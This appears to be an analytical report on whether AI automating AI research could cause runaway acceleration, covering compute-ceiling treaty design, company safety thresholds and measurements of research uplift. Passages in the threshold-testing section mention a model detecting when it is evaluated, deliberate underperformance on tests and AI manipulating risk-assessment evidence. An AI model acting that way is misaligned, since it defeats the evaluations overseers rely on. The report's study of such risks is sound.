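The model with r assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, also cover the stage when AI does only part of it. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps accelerating its own progress with no growth in human staff or chips. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. In their models, fully automating research does not guarantee either outcome.

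Their condition is based on a feedback loop in which more research effort raises efficiency, higher efficiency raises capabilities, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each step is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

They use a strength of 1 for the step from effort to efficiency, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. They have almost no data on how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, so they calculate the increase that runaway improvement would require, which is 15% for each extra point on the index.

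Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly that period, AI went from giving engineers no clear benefit to a fourfold uplift, according to an Anthropic staff survey. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out its becoming self-sustaining in the near future.

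That conclusion is fragile. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold for all software progress together. Using that estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But 9% is probably too high, because the survey asked staff about their own productivity, which they may well have overestimated, and labour is only part of research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold uplift raises total effort 2.1 times, or about 5% per point, which is below both thresholds. However, the effect of the newest models could be much stronger than the average since early 2025.

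### What a limit on chips would do

Once AI does the research, labour and experiments both run on chips, so a treaty that capped the total number of chips would constrain both. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting experiment compute to a fifth would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress with human researchers. With AI researchers, the same cut in all research chips would also remove up to four-fifths of the researchers, and the pace could fall to a fifth of what it was.

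Freezing the number of chips would do less, because more efficient software would still let the same chips run more AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's simulations assume such a freeze, and progress still accelerates in most of them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra AI researchers add nothing in their model, so there is no feedback loop, and under a freeze each doubling takes longer than the last. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and their result is an upper bound on how much a limit on chips could slow progress.

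A limit would also stop companies from buying more chips to keep their faster researchers busy. A company with four times the labour gets 2.1 times the pace from the same chips, but four times the pace if it also quadruples its experiment compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of a recent speed-up to AI. After allowing for the extra compute, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, and argues that this favours regulations that restrict research compute. A chip limit would also weaken a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

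A ceiling on training compute alone might slow the loop, if better methods help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that efficiency in the first and longest stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, new methods would stop helping once they needed more training compute than the ceiling allowed, and capabilities would stagnate however many AI researchers were at work.

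But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger and work on large runs was rewarded. Under a ceiling, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small runs, and past data cannot show how many of those remain to be found.

### Data, and work that no program can check

Some of the progress attributed to better algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it does, and Epoch AI considers this possible. Developers can gain only once from filtering bad text out of training data, but they can keep adding practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which AI could help design. If much past progress came from data that companies bought, though, estimates of r include gains that AI researchers could not repeat by thinking harder.

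AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls only by about half, and any further savings must come almost entirely from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where a program can check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

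Salvaggio thinks a closed loop would get worse with each pass. AI agents working together are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and he argues that improvement needs more varied input. This is a serious problem for a model that learns from its own opinions, but less so for AI research, because every experiment gives the model new information. The agents still have to choose which experiments to run, and those that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions chose badly.

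The loop could continue even if skills learned on checkable work transfer poorly to uncheckable work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising AI software but only slowly becomes more useful in most other jobs. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The narrow acceleration could also spread to other work, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

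### What only measurement can settle

Theory is enough to refute Good's claim that runaway improvement would "unquestionably" follow, since even if AI did all the research, easy ideas could run out faster than the number of AI researchers grew. Theory can also show which quantities matter, but not their values. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and inference, and how much training compute their models have used since 2024.

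To find out how well labour substitutes for compute, they would ideally have a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Because that is expensive, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, but would reveal little about substitution. Doubling labour gives 1.46 times the pace in his formula and 1.43 times with an elasticity of 0.7, a difference too small for any manager to notice. The two versions give clearly different results only when labour grows tenfold or more.

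Companies have started to release some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute. It also says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. These figures can show whether the loop is getting stronger. The value of r after full automation is harder to learn, because the historical estimates come from research led by people. Measuring it directly would require AI systems that can do the research themselves, which the proposed ceiling is meant to prevent.

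## How much automation is too much?

Every leading AI company already uses AI in its research, so anyone drafting a treaty against automated AI research has to decide how much automation to allow. A strict limit would forbid a lot of useful AI, while a loose one would leave governments little time to react if a model came close to it.

### One idea in five laboratories

In the earlier example, a researcher suspects that a model learns more from the same compute if it sees its hardest training examples last.

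In a laboratory where AI assists with research, a scientist has an idea and an engineer writes the code to test it. The AI completes lines as the engineer types, explains error messages and tidies the write-up. Without the AI, the work would take somewhat longer.

When AI writes most of the code, people still design every experiment. An engineer describes the experiment in a paragraph and gets back a few thousand lines, then spends much of the day reading them, asking for corrections and finding out why a run crashed overnight.

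Once AI can run experiments alone, a scientist types a question in the evening. By morning, a group of agents has designed an experiment, trained small models of three sizes, repeated a run that looked wrong and written up the result. The scientist then decides whether to believe it and what to ask next.

Where AI chooses the research, AI systems, rather than staff, propose several hundred ideas, estimate what each might gain and rank them. Managers set the goals and the computing budget, and they read summaries.

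A laboratory that needs no humans puts the new ordering straight into the next model's training run, so the staff could go away for a month and come back to a better model.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of a fictional company that passes through similar stages. It tracks the company's research speed with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but not for the gains from larger training runs. The company's first research model, Agent-1, brings the multiplier to 1.5 and later to 2. The scenario compares Agent-1 to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best people,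 but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

The first of four milestones is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, can do the same for all the intellectual work of AI research, including choosing experiments. The third, a superintelligent AI researcher, is vastly better at that work than the best human. The fourth, artificial superintelligence, is much better than the best human at every intellectual task.

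| What AI does | What people still do | Closest stage in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Assists | Nearly everything | Coding tools of 2024 |
| Writes most code | Design experiments, check code | Agent-1 |
| Runs experiments alone | Choose questions, judge results | Agent-2, then the superhuman coder |
| Chooses the research | Set goals and budgets | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Everything | Nothing essential | Superhuman AI researcher working unsupervised, or anything stronger |

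The milestones match the laboratories only loosely, because the milestones describe what a model can do, while the laboratories differ partly in what the company lets it do. A company with a superhuman AI researcher could require a person to approve every experiment, but it could also drop that rule quickly, without training a new model. A ceiling on training compute limits only what models can do, so it has to prevent them from gaining the ability, whatever rules a company promises to follow.

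### The companies' own thresholds

The three leading American developers have each published a level of AI research ability that calls for extra precautions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold that the company can cross in two ways. The first is if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than five times what those employees cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that the speed-up is "substantially attributable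 to the automation of research and/or engineering" and does not come mainly from extra staff or chips. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it was unclear. In a footnote, it now defines doubling the rate as making two years' progress in one, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

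OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for automated AI research. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model would meet that definition by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". That could mean four weeks, and OpenAI would have to sustain the pace for several months. A separate OpenAI document on legal compliance, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

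OpenAI's fivefold threshold implies far more research than Anthropic's twofold one. Anthropic illustrates its rule with a baseline year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate gives a gain of 81 times in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one and matches the multiplier of Agent-2. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra chips for experiments, the staff would have to work about 7.4 times as fast. His own figure of 5.3 is lower because he gives algorithms a larger share of past progress than this example does. On the same assumptions, a fivefold rate requires nine years of algorithmic progress in one, with staff working about 54 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two companies start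 from different baselines, but a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold before it came near OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The September 2025 version had two for AI research. One was for AI that had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the other was for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. The new version's chapter on AI research has a tracked level for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation, but only critical levels for research ability.

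Crossing these lines has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The halt can evidently end, because the same rule applies to cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has released models it rates Critical there. Anthropic promises only to delay development, and only while it has a significant lead over competitors. It recommends that every developer at this level show that its models are safe from theft or misuse by even a leading state, and from misuse by the developer's own chief executive, but it says it cannot commit to meeting those standards alone.

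Each company also judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluator when OpenAI documented GPT-5.5, although outside organisations had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Countries that distrust each other would need a line that outsiders could check.

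### What inspectors could measure

The threshold could be set as a share of research tasks done by AI. METR uses this measure in a simple forecast, cited by IFP, which has AI doing more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Inspectors could count lines of code or completed tasks if a company opened its records, but the result would depend on how the work was divided into tasks. A company that wanted a low figure could list every human check as a separate task. High shares are also hard to interpret. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 5 times as fast. At 98% it would go 50 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. An error of one percentage point can therefore hide a doubling of research speed near the top of the scale, though it hardly matters in the middle.

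OpenAI's High level measures uplift, or how much more people get done with AI. A company could estimate this by taking AI away from randomly chosen staff for a few weeks, but this would slow its own work. The comparison with 2024 also gets harder each year, as people leave and those who stay forget how they used to work. Asking staff is less disruptive, but the results are easy to manipulate because staff may know which answer their employer would like. Staff may also think of a tenfold uplift as having ten people on their team. Cotra points out that it means much more than that, since ten people never get ten times as much done per hour as one. A rival government would have little evidence except interviews with people whose employer benefits from a particular answer.

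A threshold based on acceleration fits a treaty's purpose better than one based on automation alone, because a slow automated laboratory would do little to weaken a ceiling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use acceleration in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic measure it against a fixed earlier period, which prevents a company from resetting the baseline as its research speeds up.

But the result depends on the measure used. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Even when people agree that progress has sped up, they may disagree about why, as METR and Tadepalli do about Anthropic. A company near the limit could buy more chips and attribute its faster progress to them. A rival state could test released models, but it would know nothing about stronger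 ones that a company kept for its own use. METR's evaluators were given access inside Anthropic, but according to Cotra, the public version of their report leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative. A foreign inspector would probably see less than they did.

The remaining option is to look for research that proceeds without human approval. Anthropic uses a version of this test for reporting. Its regular public risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Jackson takes up the same problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. She asks where ordinary AI development ends and full self-improvement begins, and which ways of setting up the work need stricter safeguards.

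The same model can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how a company uses it. A model that writes training code for an engineer to review is doing routine work. If the company lets that model start training runs, judge the results and change its successor's training data, people are no longer involved in the research process.

Human approval is easy to define but can also be faked. Someone who approves a thousand experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of about 29 seconds on each, but the records will still show that a human approved every one. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems. An inspector could learn a lot from such logs, including how often people reject AI proposals. But the logs would also contain most of the company's trade secrets, so a government would be reluctant to show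 them to a rival.

Full substitution, Anthropic's other test, avoids the problem of rubber stamps because it concerns what models could do without people. But its cost limit makes it less suitable for a treaty. A model that could replace the whole staff at ten times their cost would fall outside the definition, and a government in an arms race might pay that much.

### The test comes after the training

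A FLOP ceiling has to be in force before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent. But all of these measures require a model that already exists, and most require months of working with it. OpenAI calls faster progress a lagging indicator for this reason. If a company ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months before concluding that the pace was sustained, it would have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model's weights would also exist, and nobody could later prove that every copy had been deleted.

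Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" allows it to act on a forecast, which helps a cautious company. Under a treaty, however, a government that wanted to continue could say it did not expect to reach the threshold, and no inspector could show that its forecast was dishonest.

Negotiators might try to solve this by requiring developers to test models during training and stop when one comes close to the threshold. OpenAI's rules for Critical models already apply during development, whether or not the company plans a release. But tests of a half-trained model are a poor guide to what the finished one can do, because later stages of training and better software tools can add a great deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that companies keep retraining and updating their models, so there may never be a finished one. In their scenario, Agent-2 gets new weights every day. A model could pass a test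 in January and cross the threshold by March without another large training run.

Stronger models may also be harder to test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model can underperform on purpose, OpenAI would either find a way to draw out its real ability or assume a cautious upper bound on it. Anthropic warns that at its threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and people would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

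Capability tests cannot directly set a compute ceiling. Governments would have to take the strongest model that clearly falls below the threshold, find out how much compute was used to train it, and choose a ceiling that leaves some margin for better algorithms. Tests of later models could show that the ceiling was too high, but only after someone had trained a model that crossed the threshold.

### Partial or full automation

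A threshold at full automation is easier to explain than one at partial automation, because the test is whether research continues without people. But the only conclusive way to test this is to remove the people. Such a threshold also gives no warning, because a ceiling that turned out to be slightly too high would already have allowed the model that makes ceilings hard to enforce.

A threshold at partial automation leaves some time before full automation, but nobody knows how much. In *AI 2027*, models go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave this as roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, a range of about ten weeks to five years. Ten weeks is far too short to negotiate rules, but it might be enough to enforce ones already agreed. Human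 researchers would still be needed during the transition, so restrictions on them would still have some effect.

Partial automation has no natural boundary. AI assistance gradually becomes AI that writes most of the code, and then AI that runs the tests as well. A threshold at partial automation would also forbid much more than one at full automation. IFP notes that recent gains in software engineering appear to carry over to the engineering that AI research requires. That makes it hard to rule out a model that can build and run AI experiments without ruling out one that can build ordinary software equally well. A threshold at full automation would leave more of what people use today alone, but it would still rule out the systems that some researchers hope will solve alignment.

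Companies can soften this choice by setting more than one threshold. Google DeepMind's tracked levels do this in some areas, and Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. Governments could likewise begin inspections at one level and restrict research at the next. IFP argues that naming thresholds in advance can also make agreement easier, since people disagree about slowing AI partly because they disagree about how much automation is possible. Someone who thinks full automation is decades away loses little by agreeing to rules that would apply only if it arrived.

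That bargain works for conditional rules, but a compute ceiling applies from its first day. A sceptic would have to give up larger models now to prevent something that may never happen, which makes a ceiling harder to agree on than a promise to act later.

A ceiling meant to prevent anyone from reaching full automation has to be based on partial automation. The most defensible place to set it is just below AI that can run experiments on its own. Above that point, the main remaining obstacle is research taste, which is harder to measure than coding and might improve through further training of an existing model, with no new large run for inspectors to find. But governments may be late in setting a ceiling there. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, and OpenAI already sells a model that it rates as High.

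## How much does AI speed up the people who build it?

Estimates of how much AI increases the output of researchers at the leading AI companies range from less than twofold to about fourfold. Most come from asking the researchers. A randomised trial would be more reliable, but the two run by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, involved other programmers and older models.

### Working with and without AI

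*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which took place in early 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks from their own software projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. According to andygauge's summary of the trial, the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

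The slowdown finding is now out of date because AI coding tools have improved enormously. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because so much of the later evidence relies on people's impressions. The trial may also have missed the work where AI helped most. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks from the trial that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large, open-ended ones.

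This problem got much worse in the follow-up, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no effect, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the widely shared claim that METR found an 18% productivity gain.

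METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

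*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. However, no such correction can fully account for tasks that nobody submitted.

METR is considering other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from choosing which ones to submit, but would make the work less realistic. Having each person work entirely with AI or entirely without it would drive away even more of AI's keenest users. METR has also examined 5,305 records of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but according to METR's *Notes*, it did so to find an upper bound on the gain.

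### Asking the staff

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, equivalent to finishing the same work in 75% less time. That is a far larger effect than either trial found. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought through the biases in their estimates.

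METR had already criticised a different Anthropic survey. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used that survey to help show that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR judged the survey weak evidence, objecting to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and pointing to its own research on how badly people estimate such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

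A poll of 130 people has a larger sample, but a larger group can still share the same illusion. METR still considers surveys worth running because they are cheap and can cover questions that nobody knows how to test by experiment. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced.

The time AI saves and the value of the work it does can be very different. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That is a huge gain in time saved, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to the job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

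*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If that means six people with agents are worth ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, but OpenAI's question may have been easier to answer sensibly, because managers have some experience of losing staff and almost none of imagining a workplace without AI.

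### Code, hours and tokens

Company records don't rely on memory, but they mostly measure activity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If writing code used to take half of an engineer's week, making it instantaneous would only double the engineer's speed, however many extra lines the AI produced. People also change what they work on when code is faster to write, which makes the speedup harder to calculate. Thomas Kwa of METR uses standard economic assumptions to account for this, and argues that the eightfold figure implies an uplift of plausibly more than 2 for individual researchers.

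More code is also a burden if it is bad. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their colleagues', though some disagree. The company has so much new code that human review has become a bottleneck.

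Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, with a person supervising. The estimate weights each task by how long it would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the 26% took no human time, the staff would get through their work only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a fourfold uplift would therefore have to come from the other 74%, where Claude helps but does not lead.

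OpenAI's figures have grown even faster. *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the time that agents spend running and divides it into eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for each human workday. In October the figure was 5.7 per researcher, which The Rundown AI describes as an elevenfold increase.

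eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours on a useful result, and an agent that starts four others can add five workdays in a day. Spending tells a similar story. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 in October. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Nobody suggests that researchers became 56 times as productive, so use has clearly risen much faster than uplift.

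The number of experiments is closer to what matters for AI progress. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so its researchers would have run more experiments even without help from AI.

### What agents can finish by themselves

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anthropic says the horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

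If that pace has continued, the best models at the end of 2026 should have a horizon of about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. METR needs longer tasks to check this. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated by February.

Agents do much worse on work inside OpenAI than on METR's tasks. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human intervention. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore around three hours or less, a fraction of the length for METR's tasks.

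Several things could explain the gap. A benchmark task has to be self-contained and easy to score, whereas a real one may depend on what a colleague said last week. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's method may contribute too, since it uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and leaves out tasks whose outcome is unclear. Whatever the reason, a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks does not mean a researcher can hand over two days of work and expect to get it back finished.

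Success rates on real work are still rising quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. By October, they were finishing more than 23% of the longer tasks. Taken at face value, this means that the length of task they could handle at work more than doubled in seven months. But researchers were also learning which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cannot separate the effect of this from improvement in the models.

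With human help, agents can complete many tasks they would fail alone. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figures for unaided work suggest that such an intern still needs a lot of direction.

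Anthropic reports a higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks without needing corrections, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the results, and Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by length, so the two companies' figures cannot be compared directly.

### When somebody else sets the goal

Agents do best when someone has already decided what counts as success. The program that Anthropic asks each new model to speed up is a good example, because the agent can change the code, time it and try again. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, but Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program left, so the result does not mean that real training runs could go 52 times as fast. Comparing it with a skilled person's fourfold gain is more informative.

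The agents had more freedom in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, because they came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They did far better than the two human researchers, but they worked for 800 hours, while two people working full-time for a week put in about 80. But the agents' hours cost only about $22 each in computing, so a company could easily buy more.

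The August 2026 experiment in which agents beat experienced alignment researchers also used failures that the agents could measure. These are strong results for agents that have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues instead tested agents on an open question with no score, and both papers the agents wrote were rejected.

### Which parts of research still need people

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. Running experiments is the closest to full automation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for the agents at monitoring training runs. Researchers also rely less on colleagues when something breaks. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal help channels have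 fallen, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help people fix their experiments.

AI helps less evenly with building. Agents now write most of the code, but they succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. People also still have to review much of the agents' code.

Automation lags furthest behind in deciding what to do. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because plans are much shorter than programs and would be a small share even if agents did all the planning. Researchers gave OpenAI more persuasive evidence when they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas in a sample of those behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent,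 Codex, had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Tests of research taste also show improvement from a low level. In Anthropic's test on decisions where researchers went wrong, the best model's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But the score was only about 20% on decisions where the researcher had chosen well. At those rates, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong in over two-thirds of decisions. Models also did poorly on TASTE, a 2026 test of how well they judge research proposals.

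This weakness limits the speed-up only to the extent that AI research needs good taste, and Anthropic argues that most of it doesn't. It says that new ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 8%, and agents did everything else without taking up any human time, each researcher could get about 12 times as much done while still choosing every project.

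## Is AI development as a whole already speeding up?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, according to the most detailed outside study so far, which METR published on 5 November 2026. There is less evidence about other companies, and people who accept METR's figure disagree about how much of the speed-up AI itself has caused.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

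In October 2026, Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls about how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and even if the model did make staff 12 times as fast, AI progress would not speed up by the same factor.

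An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the chips to run it. By Greenblatt's formula, multiplying labour by twelve without adding chips would make algorithmic progress about 3.9 times as fast. Overall progress, which also depends on larger training runs, would be about 3 times as fast.

Cotra points out that even that pace would last only if the uplift kept growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company's researchers could be far more productive than two years ago while its models improved only slightly faster, so measuring the models directly is better.

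### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, though Anthropic did give it free use of its models.

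METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR's figures vary a good deal with the method:

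| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analyses of the benchmark scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the last year as it used to make in two.

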